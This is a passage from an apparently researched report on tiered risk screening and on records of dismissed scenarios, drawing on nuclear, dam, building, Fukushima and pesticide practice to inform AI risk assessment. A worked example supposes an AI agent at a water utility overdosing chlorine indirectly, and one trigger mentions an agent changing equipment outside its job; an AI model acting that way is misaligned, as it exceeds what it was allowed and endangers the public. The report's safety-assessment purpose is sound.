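| Likelihood | 0.51 outages a year from all wrong settings, with a range of 0.11 to 1.4 |
| Sensitivity | A separate sensor for the limit cuts this to 0.0145. A better operator hardly changes it |
| Kind of harm to society | Failure of critical infrastructure |
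| How the harm could spread or combine with others | A hospital on the same main could lose water during an emergency |

PRA for AI uses broad bands for severity and likelihood, where this entry has a description and a number.

Assessors also describe the system as a whole, including its safeguards and intended uses. Before moving to the next part of the hazard list, they write down why they think they have considered enough scenarios in the current one. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell whether a short list means there are few dangers or the assessor stopped looking too soon. At the end, the spreadsheet produces a fixed, dated copy so that nobody can later change the reasoning to match what happened.

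The log has two gaps as a model for screening. Its required fields don't include what would reopen an entry. Assessors also choose which pathways to analyse partly by a first impression of severity, so a scenario that seemed mild may never get an entry. Anyone who uses the log for a tiered assessment should add a dismissal record that lists every scenario screened out, the reason, and what would reopen it.

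### Two entries for one dismissal

The utility dismissed the scenario in which the agent puts too much chlorine in the water. A useless entry would read: "Chlorine overdose. Judged unlikely." A reviewer can agree or disagree with that, but has no way to test it. A better entry is only slightly longer:

| | |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent raises the chlorine dose above the safe limit and people drink the water |
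| Covers | Version 3 of the agent, normal operation, until 31 December |
| Reason for dismissal | The agent can't send commands to the dosing equipment |
| Evidence | On 4 March an engineer tried to reach the dosing controller from the agent's account and failed |
| Assumption | No operator changes the dose on the agent's advice |
| Reopen if | The agent gets new tools or a new model; anyone connects the controller to the agent's network; an agent elsewhere changes equipment it was not supposed to touch; a repeat of the March test succeeds |
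| Assessor | Name and date |

A reviewer can repeat the March test and ask the operators whether they take the agent's advice on dosing. Within a few minutes, the reviewer may also notice a possible error in the reasons for dismissing the scenario. If the equipment adds chlorine at a fixed rate, the agent could double the concentration by halving the flow of water, without sending the equipment a command. The assessor then has to find out whether the dose adjusts to the flow.

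Nuclear inspectors look for the same kind of mistake. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021) warns them that a change to one component can affect another, and that a word search of the safety report might miss that effect. For example, the report may describe a pump without mentioning its bearings, though new bearings could change how the pump performs. The owner must evaluate a change in full unless they can conclude that it has no adverse effect.

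The conclusion should also cover only what was examined. In comments on a draft appendix to NEI's guidance, NRC objected to examples that concluded "screens out" after examining a single aspect of a change. It preferred "does not screen in" for that aspect. By the same logic, the utility has dismissed only "direct commands to the dosing equipment", not "chlorine" as a whole.

### Reopening an entry

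The four triggers in the chlorine entry cover the main ways a sound dismissal can go out of date. In each case, a different person is likely to notice first:

| Trigger | Example | Who notices first |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | The supplier replaces the model with one that can write and run its own programs | Whoever approves updates |
| New access | A technician puts the dosing controller on the agent's network | The network administrator |
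| Incident | An agent at another utility changes equipment outside its job | The safety manager |
| Failed assumption | Operators turn out to follow the agent's advice on dosing | A shift supervisor |

Most of these people will never read the dismissal record, so the utility has to put the question where they will see it, such as on the form a technician fills in before connecting anything to the network. Owners of US nuclear plants do something similar when they check proposed changes against the safety report before making them.

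Wisakanto and colleagues recommend naming an owner who is responsible for starting the next assessment when a trigger occurs, such as a major model update, a newly discovered exploit or a scheduled review. An organisation could also track a measurement, such as how well a model deceives people in tests, and reassess after a sudden jump.

It helps if the assessor can search the record by assumption. They might have dismissed forty scenarios on the assumption that the agent's account has no access to other equipment. If that turns out to be false, they need to reopen all forty, but they won't know which ones those are if they wrote only "judged unlikely" for each.

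### Auditing the dismissals

Triggers help only with dismissals that were right at first. To estimate how many were wrong from the start, an auditor can analyse a random sample of dismissed scenarios in full. The auditor should not have done the screening, and should choose the sample after the record is final.

Suppose the auditor analyses 30 dismissals and finds no errors. If a share *q* of all dismissals were wrong, the chance of such a clean result would be

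(1 − *q*)³⁰

For *q* = 10%, this is about 4%. For *q* = 9.5%, it is 5%. So the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the dismissals are wrong, which is weaker than most people would expect from a perfect score. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size. If each full analysis takes 200 hours, as in the earlier example of 200 scenarios, the costs rise quickly:

| Dismissals analysed, with no errors found | Share that could still be wrong | Hours |
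|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,000 |
| 30 | 10% | 6,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 60,000 |

These figures apply to a long list, but its exact length hardly matters because precision depends mostly on the number of entries sampled, not the percentage. EFCOG's *Comprehensive USQ Process Assessments*, advice from contractors who run US government nuclear sites, likewise suggests that a smaller percentage may be enough at a site that produces 200 safety-question documents a year than at one that produces only a few.

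The 10% is also a share of the dismissed scenarios, not of the serious ones. In the earlier example, 10 of the 200 scenarios were serious, and the cautious screen dismissed about 133. If it had dismissed all 10 serious ones, a random sample of 30 dismissals would include none of them about 7% of the time, so a clean audit doesn't quite rule out that the screen missed every serious scenario.

A quicker way to test whether the screen misses serious scenarios is to add 30 that are already known to be serious to the list before screening. If the screen passes all 30 on for more analysis, it probably misses no more than about 10% of scenarios like them. At 2 hours each, this takes 60 hours instead of 6,000. SaferAI's check with falsified probabilities worked in a similar way. It is hard to find scenarios that are known to be serious but aren't obviously so. Disguised versions of real incidents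 may be the best available, though an assessor who follows the news will recognise some of them.

One error in a sample of 30 raises the upper limit from about 10% to about 15%. The reason for the error is usually more useful than the new percentage. If the assessor dismissed a scenario because they wrongly thought a safeguard was independent, the auditor should check every other dismissal that relied on that safeguard.

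NRC audits a non-random sample of real dismissals. Under NRC's *Evaluations of Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2016), inspectors visited each plant every three years and reviewed 18 to 37 items, chosen by safety significance, risk and complexity. A suggested 12 to 25 of these were screenings or similar early decisions. Inspectors asked for the actual documents before making the final choice, because titles alone don't show how complex a change is.

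Checking the dismissed scenarios with the worst potential outcomes probably finds more serious errors per hour than random sampling, but it can't give an error rate for the whole list. An auditor with enough time should do both. If 15 of a utility's dismissed scenarios have catastrophic worst cases, analysing all 15 takes 3,000 hours and leaves no sampling error for that group. A small random sample of the rest can then reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

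NRC has since cut back on these reviews. *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), in force since July, allows about 5 hours for each screening or evaluation that inspectors review and sets no minimum number. None of its five example plans includes more than one. Five hours is enough to read the documents and question the reasoning, and would have been plenty for the chlorine entry, but it is far too little to repeat a detailed analysis.

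NRC's record-keeping rules are also weakest for screened-out changes, which got the least analysis. Owners must keep records of fully evaluated changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send NRC a summary at least every two years. Neither duty covers screened-out changes, although NEI advises owners to keep the basis for those as well. This reduces paperwork, but an AI developer would do better to keep a record of every dismissal for at least as long as the system is in use.

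### Whether written reasons produce agreement

PRA for AI uses written reasons to bring assessors' estimates closer together. It adapts the Delphi method by having team members compare their assumptions and revise their estimates when the first ones differ widely. They don't have to agree, and the team keeps the highest estimate remaining after the discussion. Wisakanto and colleagues don't report a test of this procedure, and they accept that different assessors may not reproduce the same results exactly. Keeping the highest estimate helps avoid underestimating risk, but larger teams will tend to report more risk, so the record should include team size.

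Evidence from other fields suggests that writing assessments down makes disagreements easier to see but doesn't remove them. The 15 fuel depot studies after Buncefield were all written down and still disagreed enormously, though reviewers could see where a study had counted the same gauge twice. This is a good argument for writing reasons down, but it supports a narrower claim than the one PRA for AI needs.

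### What records cost

If the cautious screen dismisses 133 scenarios and each entry takes 15 minutes, recording them adds 33 hours to the 400 the screening already takes. At three hours per entry, recording would double the time tier 1 takes and leave the assessor less time to look for missing scenarios. Long forms also make people more likely to fill boxes without thinking. A reviewer can check for this by looking for the same sentence pasted into dozens of entries. If the sentence does apply to all those scenarios, they should be grouped under one entry.

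NEI allows a very brief evaluation of a very simple change, and the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lets teams keep using an existing risk register if it tracks enough information. However, Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their full method can take too many resources for an urgent decision or a small organisation.

Old entries can also bias new ones. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may anchor on the categories and examples in front of them, and last year's estimate is probably an even stronger anchor. At the Oroville dam, later reviewers relied on earlier judgements about the spillway. An assessor who reopens an entry should therefore make a new estimate first, then read the old entry to learn what its author knew, and explain any large difference between the two estimates.

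Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a detailed account of how someone could use an AI model to attack a power grid is partly a set of instructions. Dismissals can be sensitive too, since the chlorine entry would show an attacker that nobody is watching the dosing equipment for interference by the agent. Wisakanto and colleagues want developers to publish assessments of their leading models and remove only what is necessary to withhold new dangerous information. But a reviewer can't test a redacted reason. The developer can keep a full version and a public one with every removal marked, and let at least one reviewer from outside the company read the full version.

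## Nuclear plants, dams and buildings

Inspectors at US nuclear plants regularly find mistakes by the plants' owners. Most are trivial, but a few could contribute to a meltdown, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't have enough risk analysts to study them all. It has sorted them in tiers since April 2000 and has published some of its checks on the sorting. Engineers who look after dams and buildings have the same problem, with more items to assess and less data.

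### From an inspector's finding to a colour

NRC calls the owner's mistake a performance deficiency. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual in force since May, separates the mistake from its effect on the plant. If a safety pump fails because the owner never wrote a proper maintenance procedure, the deficiency is the missing procedure, and the broken pump is the condition it caused. Analysts estimate how much the condition added to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and NRC gives the finding a colour:

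| Colour | Added core damage frequency, per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The limits are ten times lower for accidents that would release a lot of radioactivity early. The NRC may change how closely it oversees a plant depending on the colour (Morgan Lewis, a law firm, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026).

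The added risk depends on how bad the condition was and how long it lasted:

added risk = (core damage frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × fraction of a year the fault lasted

Suppose a broken pump raises the frequency from 50 to 170 in a million per year. If the pump was broken for three days, the added risk is 120 × 3 / 365, or just under 1 in a million, so the finding is Green. If it was broken for a month, the finding would be White, and for a year, Red.

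An inspector doesn't have to calculate any of this at tier 1. Following NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026), they decide which of seven areas of safety the condition affects, such as the equipment that controls an accident, emergency planning or security. A series of yes-or-no questions then directs them to the right set of screening questions. For a reactor running at power, these are in NRC's *The Significance Determination Process for Findings At-Power* (2020). NRC reissued that guidance in April 2026, as NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP* (2026) records. The 2020 version included these questions:

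| Condition | Detailed analysis if it lasted longer than |
|---|---|
| A safety system with no duplicate can't do its job | The outage that the plant's operating rules allow |
| Two separate safety systems can't do their jobs | 24 hours |
| Other equipment that matters for risk doesn't work | 3 days |
| Protection against earthquakes, floods or storms is missing or degraded | 14 days, if further questions also point that way |
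| The plant couldn't carry out part of its backup plan for a long power cut in time | 21 days |

If any answer calls for more analysis, the finding goes to a detailed risk evaluation. Otherwise it is Green and the assessment normally ends.

These time limits serve as screening levels, but there is fairly little evidence for them. According to NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020), the allowed outage times do not necessarily come from risk calculations, though experience suggests that shorter outages rarely matter. Risk analysts chose the 24-hour limit by judgement and checked it with models of two plants. With one diesel generator and one cooling-water pump out of service in separate parts of the plant, a finding could become worse than Green in only three days. The limit therefore leaves a margin of about a factor of three for that pair of faults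 at those two plants.

Before the 2026 manual, inspectors used separate guidance to decide whether a deficiency was "Minor", meaning too small to count as a finding. NRC wanted that decision to depend less on personal judgement, so the manual also moved it into this screen. The screening questions now sort deficiencies into Minor, Green and those that need more work. The method for evaluating potentially serious findings did not change.

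No set of questions covers every fault, so the 2020 guidance let staff who doubted a result challenge it with other tools. Under the current manual, staff who want to screen a finding differently must take it to a review board and then get a division director's approval. This should make results more consistent. But an inspector with only a vague worry about a Green finding may not think it worth convening a board, and a vague worry may be all anyone has when the questions don't cover a fault. The process is easier for reactors that are shut down. If the questions are not conservative for a particular case, NRC's guidance tells the inspector to contact a senior analyst, who can choose a deeper evaluation.

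### The detailed evaluation

For a detailed evaluation, the inspector and a senior reactor analyst first agree on what failed and for how long. The analyst then runs the NRC's computer model of that plant. The analyst must also consider outside events such as earthquakes if the added risk from faults inside the plant is at least 1 in 10 million a year, which is a tenth of the limit for Green. This threshold makes sense because a fault that looks small on an ordinary day may matter much more in an earthquake.

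The software includes a simple tool that inspectors can use themselves. It leaves out those outside events, and users can't change how it treats common cause failures, so a senior analyst has to review the results. A second analyst must check any evaluation that comes out worse than Green.

A panel then chooses a preliminary colour. The owner can respond in writing or at a public conference before the panel makes its final decision, and can appeal afterwards. The NRC aims to finish this within 255 days of identifying the problem, though it accepts that complex findings may take longer.

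Repairs don't have to wait for the finding's colour, because the owner must follow the plant's safety rules the whole time. The delay of more than eight months, which seems slow for a finding that might be Red, mainly affects NRC's decision about extra oversight. Under the manual, panels should decide on the best information available at the time so that the delay doesn't grow.

When it isn't clear whether the owner broke a rule, and finding out would take a lot of work, NRC inspectors can use the screening questions to judge how serious the problem would be if the owner had broken it. If the risk would be very low, they can drop the issue without settling the legal question. This applies the idea of value of information, since the answer wouldn't change much.

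### How the quick tiers performed

The process originally had a middle tier. In phase 1, inspectors answered screening questions. In phase 2, they filled in worksheets from a notebook written for that plant, which gave a risk estimate to the nearest factor of ten. Analysts used full computer models in phase 3. NRC's *Significance Determination Process Task Group Report* (2002) gives the results for the 2002 fiscal year:

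| Where the assessment ended | Findings |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | More than 500, all Green |
| Phase 2 | 54, all Green |
| Phase 3 | 12 White and 2 Red |

Nearly nine in ten findings were screened out at the first tier, and about 1 in 40 turned out worse than Green. Of the 68 that went further, 54 were false alarms, in that they were still Green after a better estimate. We can't tell from these counts how many of the 500 were false dismissals, because findings screened as Green normally got no further analysis.

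NRC had tested the process for false dismissals before introducing it. Its staff took 13 events from 1996 in which a plant running at power had a chance of core damage above 1 in a million. The screening questions sent all 13 on to detailed analysis. This is a good result, but the sample is small, and by the method used earlier for auditing dismissals, it is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 21%. NRC also already knew these events were important, and a subtle fault might be harder to catch.

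NRC has since reworded some questions and added others. In 2020 it judged the changes too small to justify another test. That may be right, but a new test would take little work, and NRC has many more years of events to draw on.

Phase 2 had bigger problems. NRC started the process before the notebooks were ready, and their first versions left out some events that can start an accident. Inspectors needed the worksheets only a few times a year, found them cumbersome, and generally asked a senior analyst for help. In November 2001 one of those analysts, Troy Pruett, formally objected to how phase 2 was performing. His objection and an internal audit led NRC to set up the task group, which heard from 160 people. The group recommended keeping phase 2 but replacing the worksheets with tables of ready-made answers.

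Meanwhile, NRC staff were checking the notebooks against the plant owners' risk models. *Results of the Virgil C. Summer SDP Phase 2 Notebook Benchmarking Visit* (Reinhart, 2003) describes the check at a plant in South Carolina. The team used 37 hypothetical findings, such as a valve that fails to open, and compared the colour from the worksheets with that from the owner's model. They then made 78 changes to the notebook and repeated the comparison.

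| Worksheet result compared with the owner's model | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5 | 0 |
| The same | 10 | 17 |
| Too high | 18 | 20 |
| Fault missing from the notebook | 4 | 0 |

The first version underestimated about one finding in seven, a serious fault in a tool meant to be cautious. The revised version had no underestimates, but more than half of its results were too high. Eleven were too high by a factor of about ten and eight by a factor of about a hundred.

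The largest overestimate was for a broken battery charger, which was Red on the worksheet and Green in the owner's model. The worksheet rules assumed that the battery would run down and cut power to safety equipment. The owner expected an alarm to alert the staff, who would connect a spare charger in time.

The team scored the revised notebook on the same 37 cases it had used to correct it, so the second round was not an independent test and its zero underestimates do not establish an error rate. A test at another plant or with 37 other faults might have produced some underestimates.

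The owner's model was also a doubtful standard for judging the notebook. Its estimate for the frequency of a total loss of cooling water from outside the plant was about 3 in 100,000 a year, roughly 33 times lower than a published industry figure. For one emergency repair to the pumps' cooling, the owner assumed that operators would fail about 1 time in 600. The notebook used 1 in 10, because staff would be working under stress outside the control room and would have only about fifteen minutes. Some of the notebook's apparent overestimates may therefore have reflected underestimates in the owner's model, and Reinhart recommended repeating the comparison after the owner had dealt with the team's comments. Another document published by the NRC also called for independent review of owners' models and said the comparisons would have to continue indefinitely because plants change.

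NRC eventually stopped maintaining the notebooks and kept up only its computer models, because each change an owner made to a plant left the notebook and its tables a little less accurate. For a reactor at power, NRC now goes straight from the screening questions to a detailed evaluation of the finding. A middle tier can save a lot of work when many scenarios reach it, but this one handled only several dozen findings a year and needed separate upkeep for every plant.

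### The Army's dams

The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) owns roughly 700 dams. It didn't know which ones most urgently needed repair and couldn't afford to study every dam in detail, so in 2005 it began a quick screening of all of them.

According to the engineers Schaefer and Schaaf, three teams of specialists from different fields assessed the dams. For each dam, they considered how often it would face floods and other loads, gave an engineering rating for its relative chance of failure, and estimated the deaths and economic losses a failure would cause. They started with the dams that the Corps already thought were the worst 10%, and assessed the next worst 10% in 2006. They covered about seventy facilities a year.

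At that rate the list would have taken ten years. Defense Media Network's *Dam Safety* reports that screening about 675 dams took five years, so the teams must have sped up to nearly 180 a year. They gave up some depth to do this, and the Corps described the result as a clear but basic understanding of where the risks were.

USACE's *Program Activities* gives the total as 694 dams and reports that more than 300 posed moderate to extremely high risks. The screening passed on over 40% of the dams, so ruling out the rest didn't save much work. But it also assigned every dam an urgency class, which let the Corps deal with the worst first, as USACE's *Dam Safety Program* explains. By the end of the screening, the 12 highest-risk dams were already under construction or had modification reports in progress.

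The Corps never dismisses a dam for good. Its slides, published by DNFSB, a US board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, show every dam in a continuous cycle of assessments, except during construction work. The sequence runs as follows:

1. The one-time screening gives each dam its first class.
2. A team reassesses the dam about every ten years.
3. A dam with moderate, high or very high risk enters a study phase, and the worst go first.
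4. If the study confirms a high risk, the Corps plans and builds a modification.
5. After construction, it assesses the dam again and gives it a new class.

The ten-yearly assessment is semi-quantitative. Engineers read the records, inspect the dam, list the ways it could fail, and put each one in a band for likelihood and another for consequences. Each band covers about a factor of ten, as in the better risk matrices. If that isn't enough to make a decision, the Corps carries out an issue evaluation study to examine more closely the failures that contribute most of the risk.

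People downstream need protection while these studies go on. The Corps' dam safety regulation, USACE (2014), has a chapter on temporary measures for high-risk dams, including emergency exercises. The Corps can also lower the lake behind a dam, as it did in 2007 at Wolf Creek Dam in Kentucky, where water was seeping through the foundation. The repair was finished in 2013.

Reassessment can change a dam's class even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. In May 2019 the Corps raised Prado Dam in southern California from moderate to high urgency after a periodic review found that the spillway, the channel that carries surplus water past a dam, might perform poorly in a large flood (Insurance Journal, 2019). More than 1.4 million people live and work downstream. The dam had always operated without incident, but no storm had been large enough to send water over the spillway, so that record was almost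 no evidence of how the spillway would perform.

Ten years is a long time to wait for a second assessment if the first was wrong. But a fixed date means somebody will look again even if nobody suspects a mistake, which is an advantage over a dismissal record that relies entirely on triggers. A new assessment helps only if the team questions what earlier teams believed, which the teams at Oroville did not do.

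### Oroville, 2017

Oroville Dam, a state-owned dam in northern California, is the tallest in the United States. Its main spillway is a long concrete chute. If the lake gets too full, water also flows over a separate emergency spillway, a concrete weir at the top of what was then a bare hillside.

On 7 February 2017, part of the chute broke up while operators were releasing water after heavy rain. They reduced the flow to limit the damage, but the lake kept rising, and on 11 February water went over the emergency spillway for the first time since the dam opened in 1968. The hillside eroded quickly towards the weir. The next day, officials feared that the weir would collapse and ordered about 188,000 people to leave their homes, but the weir held.

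A team of independent engineers concluded in a January 2018 report that water had probably got through cracks and joints in the chute and lifted a slab from below. The fast-moving flow then tore away the slab and the poor rock underneath. The concrete had begun to crack above its drains soon after construction, and the drains had carried a surprising amount of water. Engineers thought this was unusual at first, but soon came to regard it as normal and kept patching the cracks.

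The state and its regulators had inspected the dam many times. Engineers had also held formal workshops to list the ways it could fail, but none had identified the failure that occurred. The original construction records contained evidence that the rock was poor in places, but later reviewers mostly relied on earlier reviewers' belief that the foundation was sound.

The error with the chute was in the listing step, so a more cautious screening level would not have helped. More inspections of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped much either. The investigators said physical inspections were not enough and recommended periodic reviews that go back to the original design and construction. Such a review takes far longer than reading the last report, so a dam owner with many structures would have to choose a few to review at a time.

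Three environmental groups had, however, identified the danger at the emergency spillway. In 2005 they warned the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that the hillside could erode and asked it to require a concrete covering. The commission's staff concluded in 2006 that the spillway met its engineering guidelines, and the hillside was not covered. Screening failed here because a design can meet the rules and still be dangerous, a problem that NRC's guidance warns about.

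Congress later told three federal agencies, including the Corps, to have outside experts review how they used risk assessment for dams. *National dam safety practices reviewed in tri-agency report* (Allen, 2023) describes the year-long review.

### Screening buildings from the street

A city in an earthquake zone may have tens of thousands of buildings and only a few engineers who can assess them. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency publishes a quick screening method, FEMA P-154 (third edition, 2015). A trained screener looks at a building from the street, often for less than half an hour, and fills in a form. The screener starts with a basic score for the type of structure, then adds or subtracts points for features such as age, soil and an irregular shape.

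The score *S* is a rough estimate of the chance *P* that at least part of the building would collapse in a very strong earthquake:

*S* = −log₁₀ *P*

A score of 2 means 1 in 100 and a score of 3 means 1 in 1,000. The usual cut-off is 2, and a building that scores lower should get a detailed evaluation from an engineer.

In a region of high seismicity, a small wood-frame house starts at 3.6, or about 1 in 4,000. If a weak ground floor takes off 1.2 points, the score falls to 2.4 and the chance rises to 1 in 250, so the house still passes. A building of unreinforced brick starts at 1.0, or 1 in 10, and fails before the screener looks at anything else. This resembles the Ohio soil samples, which all exceeded the arsenic limit. In a city with thousands of brick buildings, the cut-off mostly separates brick buildings from the rest, so the city needs another way to decide which brick buildings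 to study first.

Engineers often use ASCE 41, a standard from the American Society of Civil Engineers, for the detailed evaluation. It has three tiers of its own:

| Tier | What the engineer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Goes through checklists for that type of building and does some quick calculations |
| 2 | Analyses the possible weaknesses that tier 1 found |
| 3 | Analyses the whole building, often with a detailed computer model |

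Tier 2 takes less work than tier 3 because the engineer can concentrate on the items that failed a checklist. This works only if the checklist suits the building, so the standard requires many tall or unusual buildings to go directly to tier 3.

### Do low scores predict damage?

It is hard to check P-154 scores against the damage from a single earthquake. Suppose 200 buildings all score exactly 2, meaning each has a 1 in 100 chance of collapsing in an earthquake of the strength the score assumes, and such an earthquake hits every one of them. If the scores are right, about two buildings should collapse, but there is a 13% chance that none will, even if they fail independently. Most earthquakes are weaker than the one the score assumes, which makes collapses rarer still. A survey after one earthquake can therefore show whether low-scoring buildings did worse than high-scoring ones, but it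 provides little evidence about whether a score of 2 really means 1 in 100.

An early comparison of this kind used an even simpler measure than P-154. In 1997 the engineers Ahmed Hassan and Mete Sozen studied 46 low-rise concrete buildings that had been through the 1992 earthquake in Erzincan, Turkey. They compared the cross-sectional area of each building's columns and walls with its floor area, and found that buildings with little column and wall for their size tended to suffer worse damage. This is encouraging for quick methods, because anyone can work out the ratio with a tape measure and a floor plan. But Hassan and Sozen proposed their measure after the damage had happened, so it needed testing in other earthquakes, much as NRC's notebook needed testing on new faults.

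Quick visual methods are weakest when the defect is hidden. The Canterbury Television building in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated from the late 1980s and stayed in use after inspectors checked it following an earthquake in September 2010. It collapsed in another earthquake on 22 February 2011, killing 115 people. A royal commission found that the design had not met the building rules of its own time. The inspectors were checking for damage, not using P-154, but a P-154 screener on the pavement would also have seen a fairly modern concrete office block. P-154 gives extra points for modern design rules, on the assumption that the designer followed them.

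The screening form also has no column for cost. A building can fail every tier and remain unstrengthened for decades because the owner can't or won't pay for the work.

### Fukushima, 2011

A good estimate of the tsunami danger to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant existed nearly three years before the accident. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had put the main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 on ground 10 metres above sea level. By 2002 the company assumed that a tsunami could reach 5.7 metres.

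In the same year, a Japanese government research body warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the deep trench off the country's north-east coast, including the stretch near Fukushima where no such event was on record. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that the water from such a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. In July their managers decided to ask Japan's society of civil engineers to study the assumptions further, and did not start building protection against a wave of that height. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011.

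The tsunami came four days later and rose to about 14 or 15 metres. It flooded the basements that housed most of the backup generators and electrical switchgear, and three reactors melted down.

In 2012, an inquiry commissioned by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity. The risk assessment had therefore included this scenario, nobody had permanently screened it out, and a detailed analysis had given an alarming result. But TEPCO's managers ordered more study instead of protecting the plant in the meantime, and the regulators didn't make them act.

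The managers had reasons for their decision. The 2008 figure assumed an earthquake in a place where no earthquake of that kind was known to have happened, and experts disagreed about whether to take it seriously. A sea wall would also have been expensive and might not have been ready in time. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable to people who had fled the area. The majority reasoned that protection designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was much larger and struck from a different direction.

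This is a reasonable defence of not finishing a wall, but a weaker one of doing almost nothing. TEPCO could have made some rooms watertight or put spare batteries and generators on higher ground, for much less money and without waiting for experts to agree. The owner of the Tokai Daini plant, further down the coast, took a similar measure after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate. It raised the wall around the pumps that cool the backup generators. Workers had not finished sealing the wall when the tsunami arrived in March 2011, and one of the three pumps flooded. The other two kept running, and the plant shut down safely.

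## Pesticides and fisheries

Pesticide and fisheries scientists can check how often quick screens miss something serious. They can add pesticide to an experimental pond, or follow a fish stock for decades, and compare the result with the screen's prediction. Engineers seldom get this chance because reactor meltdowns and dam failures are rare. Scientists have now made such comparisons for dozens of pesticides and fish stocks, and the error rates range from fairly reassuring to poor.

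### From a water flea to a pond

Some of the pesticide sprayed on a field drifts or washes into nearby ditches and streams. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) explains how to assess the risk to aquatic life in its *Guidance on tiered risk assessment for plant protection products for aquatic organisms* (2013). Assessors predict the concentration in the water and compare it with the highest acceptable concentration. If the prediction is below that limit, they can stop. Otherwise they may refine the prediction, the limit or both.

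At tier 1, the limit comes from laboratory tests on a few standard species, usually a water flea, a trout and a green alga. In short-term (acute) tests, technicians find the concentration that kills or immobilises half the water fleas or fish within two to four days, and the assessor divides the lowest result by 100. In long-term (chronic) tests, they find the highest concentration that has little or no effect on growth or reproduction, and the assessor divides that by 10. Dividing the results allows for wild species that are more sensitive than the laboratory ones.

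Tier 2 uses data from more species. The assessor can take the geometric mean of the results within a group, such as crustaceans, and divide by 100 again. With at least eight species, the assessor can instead fit a curve called a species sensitivity distribution to the results and read off the concentration that would harm only the most sensitive 5% of species. The extra data justify a smaller safety factor, usually between 3 and 6 for acute tests.

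In tier 3, researchers stock ponds or tanks with a community of plants and small animals, dose them at several concentrations and watch the populations for weeks. The assessor can then set a threshold limit, which allows only negligible effects on any population, or a recovery limit, which allows some harm if the population recovers in time.

Brock (2013), in *Practical examples on active substance risk assessment*, assesses an unnamed fungicide at all three tiers. Farmers spray it on winter wheat once in spring, and computer models predict peak concentrations of 0.163 to 5.05 micrograms per litre in 14 ditches, streams and ponds.

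| Tier | Calculation | Limit, micrograms per litre | Waters that pass, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, acute | Most sensitive species, 18.2 / 100 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 1, chronic | Most sensitive species, 7.5 / 10 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 2, acute, average | Crustaceans, 246 / 100 | 2.46 | 3 |
| 2, acute, distribution | Most sensitive 5% of invertebrates, 23.04 / 6 | 3.84 | 8 |
| 3, threshold | Lowest dose with slight, brief effects, divided by 3 | 3.03 | 3 |
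| 3, recovery | Dose with effects that soon disappeared, divided by 4 | 5.09 or 5.90 | 14 |

Two of the figures are doubtful. The eight crustacean results that Brock lists have a geometric mean of about 165, not 246. Using 165 would lower that limit to 1.65, but the same three ponds would still pass. Brock also gives two values for the recovery limit, but the highest prediction is below both.

Every ditch and stream passes the assessment if regulators accept temporary harm, and none does otherwise. More testing can't settle whether to accept that harm.

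The distribution limit, 3.84, is also higher than the threshold limit from the pond study, 3.03, and five streams have predicted peaks between the two. An assessor who looked only at acute tests would have wrongly dismissed the risk to those streams at tier 2. Applying the chronic limit of 0.75 prevented that mistake.

### Simulated animals

A pesticide often passes through a stream in short pulses, but laboratory tests usually keep the concentration fairly steady. Assessors can allow for this at tier 2 with computer models of how a substance builds up in an animal's body and damages it. The safety margin is the number by which they must multiply the whole predicted series of pulses to kill half the simulated animals.

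*Application of TKTD models in aquatic ERA for pesticides* (Brock, Arena and colleagues, 2019) tests the tiered approach on an invented insecticide, using data from two real ones. The highest predicted concentration is 0.035 micrograms per litre. The tier 1 limit is 0.004. Averaging data from more species barely changes that limit, and a species sensitivity distribution raises it to between 0.013 and 0.026, so the insecticide fails all three assessments. With toxicokinetic-toxicodynamic (TKTD) models, the margin for the most sensitive 5% of species is between 7.3 and 34, depending on the stream and the type of model. The required margin is 3 to 6, so the insecticide passes.

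This pass looks weak because the uncertainty range around the margin of 7.3 runs from 2 to 40, so the true margin could be below even the smaller requirement. When Brock, Arena and colleagues applied the averaging rule to the same simulated animals, the insecticide passed in only one of four combinations of stream and model. Assessors should therefore choose the rule in advance, as they would any trigger.

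### Checking the tiers against ponds

To test the lower tiers, researchers treat the threshold limit from a pond study as the correct value. If the tier 1 limit is lower, tier 1 would have protected the pond. If it is higher, tier 1 would pass some harmful concentrations, which are called false dismissals. Surveys of real streams can't easily replace pond studies because too many other things affect the animals there.

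Brock, van Wijngaarden and colleagues summarise the results for insecticides and herbicides in *Are the Tier-1 effect assessment approaches in the EFSA Aquatic Guidance Document*. Rico, Brock and Daam (2019) made the same comparison for 18 fungicides in *Is the Effect Assessment Approach for Fungicides as Laid Down*, though not every fungicide had enough data for every test.

| Limit | Cases in which it was low enough |
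|---|---|
| Insecticides, tier 1, acute | 93% |
| Insecticides, tier 1, chronic | 83% |
| Herbicides, tier 1 | 8 of 10 |
| Fungicides, tier 1, acute | 12 of 14 |
| Fungicides, tier 1, chronic | 15 of 17 |
| Fungicides, tier 2 distribution without fish, acute | 5 of 8 |
| Fungicides, tier 2 distribution, chronic | 6 of 6 |

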